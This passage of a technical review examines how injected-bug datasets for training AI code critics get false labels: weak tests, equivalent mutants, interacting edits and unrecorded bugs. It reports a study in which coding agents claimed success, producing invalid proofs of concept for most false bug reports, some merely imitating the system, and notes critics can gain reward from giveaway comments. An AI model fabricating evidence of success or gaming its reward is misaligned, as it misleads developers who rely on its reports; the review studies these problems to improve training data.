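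One of the faulty repairs was to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The tool's repair skipped the coordinate check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. A new test that tried to create such a point revealed the mistake.

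These were failed repairs of real issues, so the percentages don't carry over directly to injected errors. But weak tests can put false labels in a critic's training data in two ways. A developer may treat a program as clean because it passes its tests, although it contains unrecorded errors. Or the developer may reuse the edits that no test exposed as examples of correct code, which labels some real bugs as correct. Discarding those edits loses training data but adds no false labels.

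### Misleading failures and missed bugs

A failing test proves an error only if the specification requires what the test checks. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter out tasks from the original SWE-bench whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. Suppose a test requires the exact wording of an error message, but the specification only requires an error. A change that rewords the message would then pass every step of the rule and enter the dataset as a bug.

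A test can be wrong even if the original program passes it, because developers often write tests to fit the existing program. If a program and its test share a mistake, an edit that corrects the program makes the test fail, and the dataset records the repair as a bug. A wrong test can also affect the bug's description. In SWE-smith, for example, a model writes each description after seeing the edit, one of the failing tests and the test output.

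The opposite problem is a real bug that no test notices. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, studied this in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. They injected 122 faults, one at a time, using a rule-based program and two language models trained on real bugs. After each injection they ran a standard series of operations, such as starting a virtual machine and attaching storage to it. They used four oracles:

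- The system's replies to requests showed errors that a customer would see.
- Checks of the system's actual state showed, for example, whether data written to a storage volume could be read back.
- Log files showed internal errors.
- Coverage measurements showed whether the altered code had run at all.

In one case, the system reported that it had attached a storage volume, but the volume was unusable. Only the attempt to write and read data revealed the fault. On Nova, the OpenStack service that manages virtual machines, 30.4% of the rule-based faults were silent in this sense. A developer who looked only at the system's replies would have discarded these faults as harmless.

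Security bugs are also easy to miss, because triggering them may need an input that no ordinary user would send. Other bugs never produce a wrong result. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Firefox's JavaScript engine that only makes certain code slow. A loop that negated the text "2147483648" took 165 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the text "42". Confirming such a bug requires a timing test. Similarly, a bug in machine-learning code may show up only in the trained model's performance.

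The exposing-test rule also favours bugs that affect many inputs. Suppose one edit makes the output wrong for half of all inputs and another for 1% of them. Ten random tests expose the first with probability 99.9% and the second with probability 9.6%. If a developer starts with equal numbers of both kinds, the rule keeps about ten of the first kind for each one of the second.

Language models may make the imbalance worse before any test runs. On Nova, 28.6% and 22.7% of the two models' faults crashed a service as it started, compared with 4.3% of the rule-based faults. The models also produced fewer silent failures. De Rosa and colleagues required only that the models' edits be valid code that could run on the system, so a test filter doesn't explain the difference. The difference persisted on the 20 Nova functions that all three injectors altered, but the numbers are small, with six and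 five crashes for the models and one for the rules. None of the injectors caused a startup crash on Cinder, the storage service.

A critic risks learning to report only obvious errors, much as CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare in its training.

### How far better checks go

Running more tests is the simplest remedy. Wang and colleagues caught the 7.8% of repairs by running the rest of the developers' existing tests. Checks of a system's state, like those in the OpenStack experiment, also catch many silent failures. But any extra test may be flaky or overly strict. Adding tests without repeating the runs or comparing the tests with the specification may mean losing fewer real bugs but getting more false error labels.

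Another option is to run the corrupted program and the original on new inputs and compare their outputs. The original serves as the reference, so nobody has to work out the right answers first. On `largest`, a few random lists of two numbers would expose the shortened loop. In large projects, it is hard to find inputs that reach the changed code. Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, traces which functions lead from the existing tests to that code, then prompts a language model with both versions to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other.

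A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, though. When Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the repairs that behaved differently from the developers' own, they judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. Many of the issues were too vaguely worded to settle which behaviour was right. The share is probably higher for injected edits, because they are meant to introduce errors rather than fix them.

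Comparison can still produce false error labels when an input lies outside the specification. For example, a function might compute factorials by multiplying and counting down while `n > 0`. Changing the condition to `n != 0` makes no difference for zero or any positive integer, but for −1 the original returns 1 and the edited version never finishes. Bottman and Oblomkov's oracle would accept −1 as a counterexample, although the factorial of −1 is undefined. A developer can prevent this by restricting the inputs if the allowed ones are documented.

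A more ambitious approach starts from a description of the bug and generates a proof of concept, a script or input that triggers the bug in the real system. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary coding agents are poor at this because they tend to claim success. They gave two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large systems. The agents should have answered that no proof was possible for the false reports, but Claude Code produced a supposed proof for 96% of them and Codex for 85%. Some invalid proofs were separate programs that imitated the system without running it. Newer models may do better.

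ANYPoC, built by Zhao and colleagues, divides the work among agents. One checks the facts in the report, and a second writes and runs the proof of concept. A third decides what evidence would confirm the bug and reruns the proof of concept in a fresh workspace, without seeing the second agent's reasoning. With the same two underlying models, ANYPoC rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports. Half of these reports came from a pool that ANYPoC had already rejected, which biases the overall result in its favour. Of the other 48, which came from human users, it rejected 40 and 47.

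But many real bugs remain unconfirmed. ANYPoC produced valid proofs for 62 and 61 of the 96 true reports, compared with 43 and 47 for the ordinary agents, and cost about twice as much per report. Failing to produce a proof is therefore weak evidence that an edit is harmless. A valid proof is strong evidence of a bug, but whether the behaviour counts as a bug still depends on the specification. Zhao and colleagues used the system to find 121 new bugs in widely used software, and developers had confirmed 108 of them. They left out two further reports because the developers said that the behaviour was intended.

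Proofs of concept should work better for injected errors than for unknown bugs in existing software, because the error record can serve as the bug report and a developer can also run the proof of concept on the original program. If it triggers the same behaviour there, the injected edit didn't cause that behaviour.

Even with good oracles, tests leave it unclear whether some edits are bugs. In 51 of De Rosa and colleagues' 122 runs, the altered code ran but no oracle showed a failure. The system may have tolerated the fault, the operations may not have touched anything it affected, or the altered code may have been equivalent to the original. De Rosa and colleagues could not distinguish these cases in their experiment.

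## Edits that leave a program correct

Software testers have long faced the uncertainty that De Rosa and colleagues met in OpenStack. In mutation testing, they measure a test suite by making many small edits to a program and counting how many make a test fail. Each edited program is a mutant, and a mutant that passes every test is a survivor. Equivalent mutants always survive, because no test can distinguish them from the original. Identifying them among the survivors is called the equivalent mutant problem.

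### Why no procedure settles every case

No general procedure can take any two programs and decide whether they always behave alike. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker would solve that problem as well. To see why, take any program that needs no input and put it inside this function:

```
def f(n):
    finished = stops_within(program, n)
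    return False
```

The helper runs the program for at most n steps and reports whether it stopped, so every call to `f` ends. Suppose a one-word edit changes the last line to `return finished`. If the program never stops, the edited function returns False for every n, like the original. If the program stops after 1,000 steps, the two functions differ from n = 1,000 onwards. Deciding whether the edit is equivalent therefore requires deciding whether the program ever stops.

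This rules out a method that works for all programs, but many cases are easy to decide, such as the change from `>` to `>=` in `largest`. A single input with different outputs proves that an edit is not equivalent, whereas proving equivalence takes an argument about every input, and `largest` has infinitely many possible inputs because it takes a list of integers.

### Why edits survive

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, examined why tests failed to detect some edits to Java programs. They compared 15 ways of making the edits and inspected about 95 undetected edits for each. Of the 95 written by GPT-4o, 11 were equivalent, meaning they did not change the program's behaviour. In 53 cases the tests never ran the edited code. In 16 the tests ran the code but the program's data stayed the same, and in 15 the data changed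 but no test detected it.

Most of these survivors were therefore untested changes in behaviour. A coverage tool, which records the lines the tests execute, can find the 53 uncovered edits automatically, but it can't separate the 11 equivalent mutants from the remaining 31 survivors. Tests may also execute the edited line in an equivalent mutant, and the edit may even change some intermediate value.

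### How often edits change nothing

The same study measured how many edits were unusable for other reasons. In the table, a duplicate is an edit identical to the original code or to another edit. The last column comes from a random sample of edits that compiled. All four language models received the same prompt.

| Method | Failed to compile | Duplicates | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (fixed rules) | 0% | 0% | 1 of 97 |
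| Major (fixed rules) | 2.4% | 0% | 2 of 96 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 7.8% | 3 of 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.4% | 7.5% | 6 of 96 |
| Code Llama 13B | 30.7% | 37.1% | 6 of 96 |
| StarChat-β 16B | 83.6% | 12.8% | 10 of 94 |

To judge equivalence, Wang, Chen and colleagues first ran all the tests on 1,437 sampled edits, and the tests caught 860. Two of the researchers then independently inspected the other 577 and discussed any disagreements. They agreed well (kappa was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But the samples are too small to rank the models. For example, 3 equivalent mutants in a sample of 96 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. When the samples are pooled, 3 of 193 mutants (1.6%) are equivalent for the two rule-based tools, and 52 of 1,054 (4.9%) for all the methods that use large language models.

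Better prompting and training have reduced the other kinds of waste. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, gave models similar real bugs as examples and trained them on realistic edits. On average, 90.2% of the resulting edits compiled and 95.6% were not duplicates. They treated equivalent mutants as negligible because these are rare and no procedure can find them all. That is reasonable for scoring a test suite, where a few per cent hardly matter, but riskier for a developer who wants to keep the edits that survive the tests as training examples. Tests remove only real bugs, so equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the edits that remain. In the GPT-4o sample, the 3 equivalent mutants were 3% of all the edits but 9% of the 32 that survived.

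Much of the disagreement between published rates comes from this difference in what researchers count. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, looked only at survivors, up to 50 in each of 13 JavaScript and TypeScript packages. They judged 105 of 517 survivors written by Code Llama 34B (20%) to be equivalent, compared with 5 of 430 from a rule-based tool. Code Llama's share ranged from 1 of 50 in one package to 17 of 29 in another. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite earlier estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent.

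Tip and colleagues asked the model for code that behaved differently and for an explanation of the difference. But a fifth of the surviving edits didn't change the program's behaviour, so copying their explanations into the error record would record differences that don't exist. Many of these equivalent edits were ordinary rewrites, such as checking for a missing value in another way or passing a function an extra argument that it ignores. About 40% fell into a few such patterns, but a filter for them would have to examine the surrounding code. For example, replacing `if (!handler)` with `if (handler === undefined)` changes nothing unless `handler` can be zero, an empty string or some other value that JavaScript treats as false.

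In nine cases, the behaviour changed but the researchers couldn't tell whether the change mattered. One edit made the program log a message as a warning instead of an error. More testing won't settle a case like this, because the specification doesn't define which behaviour is correct.

### Unchanged programs and announced bugs

Language models can also fail by returning the program unchanged, which rule-based tools rarely do. The rate varies greatly between models. In Tip and colleagues' experiments, 922 of 9,601 suggestions from Code Llama 13B were identical to the original code, compared with 1 of 9,805 from Llama 3.3 70B.

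The task also affects how often an edit leaves the program correct. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH, which inserts privacy bugs into Meta's Android code and then writes tests to catch them. ACH uses Llama 3.1 70B to imitate a given privacy bug, even in code that may have nothing to do with privacy. Of 9,095 edited classes that compiled and passed the existing tests, 2,246 were identical to the original.

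Some edits add a comment describing a bug without introducing one. Foster and colleagues inspected 381 further survivors whose text had changed and found 137 equivalent mutants. In 93 cases, the model had added only a comment. One such comment described a bug caused by not checking whether a user was inactive, but the code below it was unchanged. If the sample is typical, about half of the 9,095 survivors were equivalent. The proportion with no visible effect may be higher, since the inspectors counted any change to the program's internal data as a difference, even if it never reached the output.

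Comments can also reveal real bugs. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from DebugBench, a collection of bugs that GPT-4 inserted. Some programs contained the comment "Here is the bug", and others had variables whose names or values mentioned the bug. The label is correct in these cases, but a critic can earn its reward by reading the comment instead of the code. More than half of the Python programs in DebugBench, 832 of 1,414, couldn't be parsed, so a critic could catch those by checking the syntax.

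Comments added by an edit are easy to clean up. A program can delete them and then compare the edited version with the original. If the two match, the edit changed no code and introduced no bug. Deleting the comments also removes any that give the bug away in the remaining examples. Variable names that reveal the bug need a separate search.

Szalontai and colleagues tried to keep their model from producing unchanged programs. They trained it to write a diff, a listing of the code that marks which lines to remove and add, using 10,310 pairs of accepted and rejected solutions by the same programmers. They excluded pairs that mostly rearranged the same characters, such as `a+b` and `b+a`, since these might teach the model to make harmless edits. They report that writing diffs worked better than writing out the whole faulty program. Still, only 12,629 of about 34,000 attempts passed their filters,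 which removed duplicates, programs that didn't parse, excessive changes and every edit that passed all the tests.

### Comparing the two programs

After this clean-up, a developer can compile both versions and compare the results. Compilers ignore comments and layout, and many do simple arithmetic in advance, so `3600` and `60 * 60` can produce the same machine code. If the compiled programs are identical, the edit is equivalent, but an equivalent edit can also produce a different compiled program. Python's compiler, for example, produces different instructions for `>` and `>=`, so this method misses the equivalent mutant of `largest`.

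Shu and colleagues report that the compiler method had an F1 score of only 10% on C programs and at most 51% on Java. But they counted each compilation failure as a wrong answer, and some of the old programs in their benchmark no longer compiled. A pipeline that has already compiled and run both versions doesn't have this problem, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

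Bounded comparison tries every input up to a certain size. There are only 39 lists of one to three numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2. Running `largest` on all of them exposes both the shortened loop, which fails on [0, 1], and the wrong starting value, which fails on [1]. The version with `>=` passes all 39.

Symbolic comparison replaces particular numbers with unknowns and uses a solver to check whether any values make the outputs differ. For a list [a, b], the original returns b if b > a and otherwise a, while the edited version returns b if b ≥ a and otherwise a. They choose different elements only when a = b, so they return the same number for every pair of integers. But the solver usually needs a limit on how often a loop repeats, so the result for two elements doesn't show whether the programs agree on longer lists. An edit that changes the output only for lists of more than 1,000 elements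 would go undetected by any check with a smaller limit.

### Searching for an exposing test

Another approach is to keep looking for an input that exposes the edit. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, gave GPT-4o-mini 7,380 rule-generated mutants from ten Python projects. In the most complex version, the model predicted how a mutant would differ from the original, ran an experiment, studied the result and tried again, up to ten times. It could declare a mutant equivalent to the original at any point, but the researchers made it continue so that they could check the claim.

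The model declared 2,427 mutants equivalent in at least one of its attempts. Further evidence refuted most of these claims:

- Tests that the model wrote for the same mutant exposed 1,086 of them.
- Tests that it had written for other mutants exposed another 599.
- The researchers sampled 122 of the remaining 742 and exposed 98 with simple tests of their own.

The other 24 in the sample seemed to be equivalent, which suggests that only about 146 (6%) of the original 2,427 were. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models should find more of the missing tests. But the 599 required no extra model calls, only the computing time to run every test on every mutant, and a developer can do the same with any model.

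The model's failure to find a test that exposed a mutant was also weak evidence that the mutant was equivalent. In a sample of 43 mutants that the model had neither exposed nor declared equivalent, 39 were detectable.

A search can also find a test that distinguishes a mutant from the original only by replacing a built-in function. One mutant changed `len(unknown) == 0` to `len(unknown) <= 0`, which normally makes no difference because a length is never negative. But a Python test can replace `len` with a function that returns −1, and the two versions then behave differently. Straubinger and colleagues counted this mutant as equivalent in normal use. A pipeline that searches for tests automatically has to forbid such replacements, or it will confirm bugs that no user could encounter.

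### Asking a model

ACH shows a model both versions of the code and asks whether they always do the same thing. Foster and colleagues compared the model's answers with what they found by inspection. Precision is the share of edits flagged as equivalent that are in fact equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent edits that the model flags. The model sometimes gave no clear answer, so the scores depend on how one counts "unsure" answers.

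The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many false error labels would remain if a developer kept every edit that the detector did not flag as equivalent.

| Treatment | Precision | Recall | Equivalent edits among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" left out | 0.97 | 0.44 | 72 of 277 |
| "Unsure" counted as equivalent | 0.79 | 0.47 | 72 of 277 |
| "Unsure" counted as not equivalent | 0.97 | 0.41 | 81 of 301 |
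| As in the second row, plus removal of identical code | 0.90 | 0.69 | 72 of 277 |
| As in the fourth row, plus removal of added comments | 0.95 | 0.96 | 8 of 259 |

The paper's text gives a recall of 0.44 for the third row as well, but its counts imply 0.41.

For Meta's purpose, precision matters more than recall, because a missed equivalent mutant only wastes the computing time ACH spends looking for a test that doesn't exist. A developer who uses the same detector to choose training bugs needs high recall, since every equivalent mutant it misses is wrongly labelled as an error. Without preprocessing, about a quarter of the bugs kept would be false, but removing comments cuts this to 3%.

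Foster and colleagues attribute the high final scores to the edits rather than to the model's skill. They had to think noticeably longer about equivalence in only 10 of the 381 cases. Most edits either clearly changed the program's behavior or clearly had no effect on it, so the detector might do much worse on edits from a model that no longer makes such obvious mistakes.

In a July 2026 study, Shu and colleagues used harder material, consisting of 3,302 pairs of original and edited Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C, with all comments removed. They averaged their scores over equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so a detector that always gives the same answer has a recall of 50%. GPT-4, restricted to answering yes or no, reached 53.8% on Java and 51.4% on C.

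Small models did far better after training on half of the pairs. UniXCoder, with 110 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 86.6% on Java, and CodeT5+, with 6 billion, reached 91.6% on C. But the training and test pairs came from the same 19 Java and 18 C programs, so these scores may not hold for unfamiliar code. The GPT-4 results are also weak evidence about current models, because the version tested dates from June 2023 and the prompt did not let it reason before answering.

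A model's judgement is more useful when the pipeline can test it. ACH prompts the model to explain how the behaviour could differ. If the model also names a specific input, the pipeline can run both versions on it instead of relying on the model's judgement.

### What each mistake costs

Keeping an equivalent mutant creates a false error label, whereas discarding a subtle bug only loses a good example. Many developers therefore discard every mutant that passes the tests, as Szalontai and colleagues did.

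Generating new edits also takes much less time than inspecting them carefully. The two people who labelled edits for Wang, Chen and colleagues spent about 13 hours each, or nearly three minutes of combined work for each of the 577 survivors. GPT-4o took 1.3 seconds to write a new edit. If a developer only needs more bugs that the tests can expose, generating another hundred edits makes more sense than studying one survivor.

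But dropping the survivors can discard many real bugs. In the sample of 96 GPT-4o edits, the tests exposed 64, and 29 of the 32 survivors changed the program's behaviour. Dropping all the survivors would discard 31% of the edits that had an effect to exclude three that had none. Keeping them all would make only about 3% of the labels false, assuming that every change in behaviour violated the specification. For ACH's edits, the same choice would make about half of the labels false. The right policy depends on both the tests and the model that made the edits, so a developer has to inspect a sample of survivors before choosing one.

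Dropping every edit that passes the tests is the wrong default when the tests are weak or when the critic is supposed to find bugs that tests miss. Generating more edits doesn't help, because the same kinds of bug will pass the tests and be dropped again. If the tests never run part of a program, no bug from that part can enter the training data. The developer can fix this by writing tests for the uncovered code.

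ACH's method is better suited to subtler bugs. It starts from survivors, the edits that existing tests fail to catch, removes those that obviously change nothing, and asks a model to write a new test for each of the rest. From 4,660 edits that its detector had not ruled out, it produced 571 tests that pass on the original code and fail on an edited version. Of these, 277 covered no new lines, so they caught bugs in code that the old tests had already run. The detector only saves effort, since an edit counts as a bug only once a test has exposed it. A critic's developer could keep those confirmed bugs and leave out the remaining survivors without labelling them buggy or correct.

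## Finding which edit is the bug, and errors nobody intended

A failing test shows that a particular edit caused a bug only if that edit is the only change. When an injection changes ten places, the failure shows that something broke, but nine of the changes may be harmless. The program may also contain errors that nobody put there on purpose, and a critic can lose reward for finding them.

### Testing each edit separately

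In *BuggyMLE* (November 2026), Wu, Qiang and colleagues described a way to sort such edits. They injected many bugs at once into machine-learning projects to make repair exercises of adjustable difficulty. Running one of these projects trains a model and produces a score rather than a simple pass or fail.

A language model inserts the bugs and has a quota of files, blocks of code and lines to change. If the corrupted project still runs, it must produce a valid score. The injection counts as harmful if the project crashes or its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the clean project's scores across runs. If nobody has measured that variation, the score must worsen by at least 10%. The model gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure.

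The threshold is needed because randomness in training can make the same code score differently on two runs. If scores follow a normal distribution and the variation is known exactly, a harmless injection crosses the threshold about once in 740 runs. If the average and the variation are estimated from three clean runs, the chance rises to about 6%. The threshold also rejects real bugs whose effect is smaller than the noise.

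This check judges the injection as a whole, so a second procedure then examines the edits individually:

1. It compares the clean and corrupted code to list the edits, and discards any that the injecting model reported but did not make.
2. Starting from the corrupted project, it reverts edits in order of their expected effect and reruns the project each time. It never puts an edit back, and it stops when the score returns to the clean range.
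3. Starting from the clean project, it applies each edit alone. An edit is harmful if the project crashes or the score falls below the clean range. Other edits have no effect or improve the score.

The first pass finds a set of edits whose removal is enough to restore the score, but it can leave harmful edits behind. The repair results show that the score can recover while bugs remain. On projects with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the score to at least 99% of its clean value in 64% of cases but fixed every bug in only 14%. Improvements elsewhere in the code had made up for the remaining bugs.

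The original injections into 22 projects contained 364 patches, each of which could change several places. When each patch was applied alone, 97 (26.6%) did not materially change the test score. Of these, 94 changed at most the validation score, which developers use to monitor a model during development, and the other three had effects below the threshold. Recording every patch as a bug that lowers the test score would have made about a quarter of the records false.

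In the hardest set of exercises, 1,042 of 1,068 edits (97.6%) lowered the test score or caused a failure on their own. Wu, Qiang and colleagues built this set separately, doubling the size of each project before injecting 23 to 60 bugs, so the higher percentage doesn't show that larger injections contain fewer harmless edits.

Reverting all the patches in the original projects restored the clean score to within 0.007%. This confirms that the list of edits was complete and the scores were reproducible. It can't show that the clean code was correct, because removing every edit recreates that code. On 14 of the 22 projects with one injected bug, Claude Opus 5.5's version ranked above the clean one. The clean code may have contained errors, or design choices that a better engineer would have made differently.

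### Edits that interact

Testing edits one at a time misses bugs that appear only when the edits are combined. Suppose a function `largest` finds the largest number in a list by starting from the first element and looping over the whole list. Starting from the last element instead doesn't change the result, because the loop still checks every number. Shortening the loop to `xs[1:]` doesn't change it either, because the function has already used the first element. With both edits, the function skips the first element and can miss the largest number.

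Two harmful edits can also cancel each other out. The usual version of `largest` starts from the first element and loops over the rest. If only the starting element is changed to the last one, the function skips the first element. If only the loop is changed to `xs[:-1]`, it skips the last. With both edits, the function starts from the last element and checks all the others, so it is correct.

| Original loop | Edit | [9, 3, 5] | [3, 5, 9] |
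|---|---|---|---|
| `xs` | Start from `xs[-1]` | 9 | 9 |
| `xs` | Loop over `xs[1:]` | 9 | 9 |
| `xs` | Both | 5 (wrong) | 9 |
| `xs[1:]` | Start from `xs[-1]` | 5 (wrong) | 9 |
| `xs[1:]` | Loop over `xs[:-1]` | 9 | 5 (wrong) |
| `xs[1:]` | Both | 9 | 9 |

Single-edit testing would record no bugs in the third program, even though that program is wrong, and two bugs in the last program, even though that program is correct. An edit that crashes a program at startup similarly masks other edits, because nothing after the crash can affect the result.

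Estimates of how often bugs interact vary widely. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for locating bugs, cites two experiments on programs with several bugs, which found interference in 67% and 80% of the programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models repair bugs without rewriting sound code, reports that only 1.65% of the passing repairs it analysed involved bugs that changed what other bugs did.

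These figures measure different things. The older experiments counted any program in which one fault hid or revealed another, whereas the benchmark counted only interactions that distorted a repair's score. The benchmark also kept its single-line bugs at least three lines apart, which probably reduces interactions, but two distant lines can still affect the same variable.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten edits have 1,023 combinations, and 50 have more than a quadrillion. Developers can instead supplement single-edit testing by removing each edit in turn from the fully corrupted program, which takes only one extra run per edit. Removing either edit fixes the function in the third program of the table and breaks it in the last. A developer would notice the interaction from either result, unless a third edit hid the difference.

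When a bug spans up to four neighbouring lines, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tries every partial repair (14 for a four-line bug) and keeps the bug only if the program still fails the tests after each one. This removes any bug that includes a harmless line, because restoring the other lines would fix the program. It also removes bugs whose edits are harmful only together, even though the combined error is real.

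The benchmark also includes bugs of up to 30 lines, which can have more than a billion partial repairs. For these, it restores only one line at a time. A harmless line can then stay in the record, because restoring it leaves the program as broken as before.

### Damage that a score misses

A harmful edit can seem harmless if the developer checks only the validation score. In one BuggyMLE project, an edit shifted the labels by one position when the project wrote its predictions. The validation score stayed at 0.953, but the test score fell to 0.017.

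The test score also fails to detect some errors. Suppose an edit makes a project calculate its validation score on data used to train the model. The predictions could stay the same while the developer gets a false impression of the model's quality. Wu, Qiang and colleagues would classify this edit as harmless, but a code reviewer should report it. Their score also would not reveal that an edit exposed private data.

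A lower score doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. Some of the injected bugs were modelling choices that suited a dataset badly, such as discarding too many negative examples. A critic can't always tell from the code alone that such a choice will lower the score, and if it learns to report the technique everywhere, it will raise false alarms. Such a choice should be recorded as one that lowers the score on this dataset.

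### Errors that the record leaves out

Even a perfect test of each edit covers only the injected errors, and real code often contains others. An, Yoon and Yoo (2021), in *Searching for Multi-Fault Programs in Defects4J*, examined a well-known collection of real Java bugs whose creators had carefully isolated one bug in each version of a program. They took tests that had exposed bugs in some versions and ran them on other versions. Of 326 versions, 311 contained between 2 and 24 known faults, so fixing only the recorded bug would leave at least one known fault in 95% of the versions. The true number could be higher, because this method finds only bugs for which somebody has written a test.

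Programs written by models can be unreliable sources too. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming-competition problems using tasks, solutions and tests written by other models. For each task, they ran several candidate solutions on the same inputs and took the most common output for each input as the right answer. They then chose a reference solution that agreed well with these answers, giving more weight to larger inputs, and checked the choice on inputs they had set aside.

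Wu, Li and colleagues inspected 150 random tasks by hand and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 19%. The expected test outputs were also wrong for 12.7% of tasks, and 10% of the tasks were not well defined. They conclude that their method does not certify solutions as correct.

Their experiment on existing competition problems, which came with trusted tests, supports the same conclusion. The references they chose from eight candidates per problem passed 92.15% of the trusted tests on average, and they describe the remaining 7.85% as the error rate. But only 85% of the references passed all 20 tests for their problem. The 85% figure matters more for critic training, because a supposedly clean program is faulty if it gives even one wrong output.

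X-Coder's data was for training models that write programs, but a developer could reuse such solutions as the programs to inject errors into. If a reference solution and its tests share a mistake, every check that compares the corrupted program with them will count the mistake as correct behaviour.

Injection can also add unrecorded errors. A model asked for one bug may tidy up a nearby line and break something else. BuggyMLE's procedure can catch this because it starts from the differences between the original and edited code instead of relying on the model's account. But a single edit, such as starting `largest` with `best = 0`, can have several effects. A critic that correctly reports one effect may then fail to match a record that describes only another.

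### Human and model bugs in one program

In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) started with 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They asked GPT-5 and a smaller open OpenAI model to add exactly one bug to each program while preserving the human one. They also asked both models to add a bug to each of 1,361 repaired programs. This produced 8,808 altered programs, some with both kinds of bug and some with only a model's bug.

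Nobody confirmed that the programs matched these descriptions. The pipeline checked syntax and compilation but didn't require the new edit to make a test fail. Some edits may have left the program's behaviour unchanged, and others could have repaired the human bug by accident. Running the tests once on a mixed program wouldn't show whether the edit added a bug, because the human bug already makes some tests fail. A developer would have to either look for tests that fail only after the edit or apply the same edit to the repaired program. Granger and colleagues generated the edits to the faulty and repaired programs independently, so the existing pairs don't allow the second check.

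Granger and colleagues also asked a model to repair 135 difficult programs, 45 of each kind. It succeeded less often when a program had both a human and a model bug, and it fixed none of the 15 mixed programs in C++. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the bugs interact, but two independent bugs are also harder to fix than one. If a model has a 50% chance of fixing each, it will fix both only 25% of the time. Showing an interaction would require a success rate clearly below the rate expected from fixing each bug independently, and the Tricky² experiment is too small for that.

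### How a critic loses reward for being right

Suppose a program has one recorded bug and one unrecorded bug. A critic that reports both scores lower than one that reports only the recorded bug, because only half of its findings match the record. Training on such examples teaches a critic not to report real bugs. The effect is worse when a program with unrecorded bugs is labelled clean, because every true finding then counts as a false alarm.

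*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared AI reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of model-generated code and writing. It counted any other finding as a false positive, even a correct report of an error that was already there. The scores can therefore understate the reviewers' accuracy, and a reviewer that found more of the original errors would score worse.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how large this problem can be. They took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked AI agents to find bugs in the old versions. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched the list. But a panel of model judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running code, confirmed 84% of the findings that didn't match. When a person graded 180 of the findings without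 seeing the panel's verdicts, the person and the panel agreed on 93% of those that neither considered inconclusive.

Suppose a critic in training reports 100 findings, of which 8 match the record and 77 of the other 92 are real bugs. With a reward of +1 for each match and −1 for every other finding, the critic would score −84. If every real bug earned +1, it would score +70. A critic that reported nothing would score 0, so training with the incomplete record would favour reporting nothing.

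This problem should usually be smaller for injected data, because a short program with one injected bug has far less room for unrecorded errors than the whole projects PROBE covers. PROBE's list contains only bugs that maintainers fixed. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would match the list only 26% to 47% of the time.

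### Comparing the remedies

The simplest precaution is to make smaller edits. Changing a single line limits accidental damage and makes it easier to tell which change caused a failure. Having the model write a diff, as Szalontai and colleagues did, makes it easier to enforce a limit on edit size. But small edits don't remove errors already in the source, and a critic trained only on single-line bugs gets no practice with errors that span several parts of a program.

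Rechecking the sources addresses those older errors, and some checks take little effort. In X-Coder's audit, 94% of the wrong test outputs came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying an input and output format, which produced tests with empty answers. A simple filter now rejects these. Having different models vote on the answers also helps. On existing problems, two solutions from each of two models gave the right output 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for four solutions from one model. Models can still share a mistake, and the wrong answer then wins the vote.

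More human review doesn't guarantee a complete record either. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), reviewers went through 50 pull requests several times to list every issue. Each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, and there was no sign that the list was nearly complete. The list also lacked 41 groups of concerns that three or more review tools had raised. Concerns shared by several tools are a sensible place to look for missing issues, though agreement doesn't prove that a concern is valid.

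Removing the injected edit and testing again helps to trace an unexpected finding, as does running a proof of concept on the original program. If the problem disappears, the injection caused it and the record may need another entry; otherwise, it was already in the source. This requires an oracle that, unlike Bottman and Oblomkov's, doesn't treat the original program's output as correct by definition.

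The remaining option is to change the scoring. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, counts only how many known problems a reviewer finds and doesn't penalise extra comments, since some may be valid. This is reasonable for comparing how much reviewers find, but as a reward it would encourage a critic to list every conceivable problem. CodeReviewBench instead counts a comment as useful if the programmer acts on it. That works for tools in daily use, but when the bug is artificial, there is no programmer to act on the comments.

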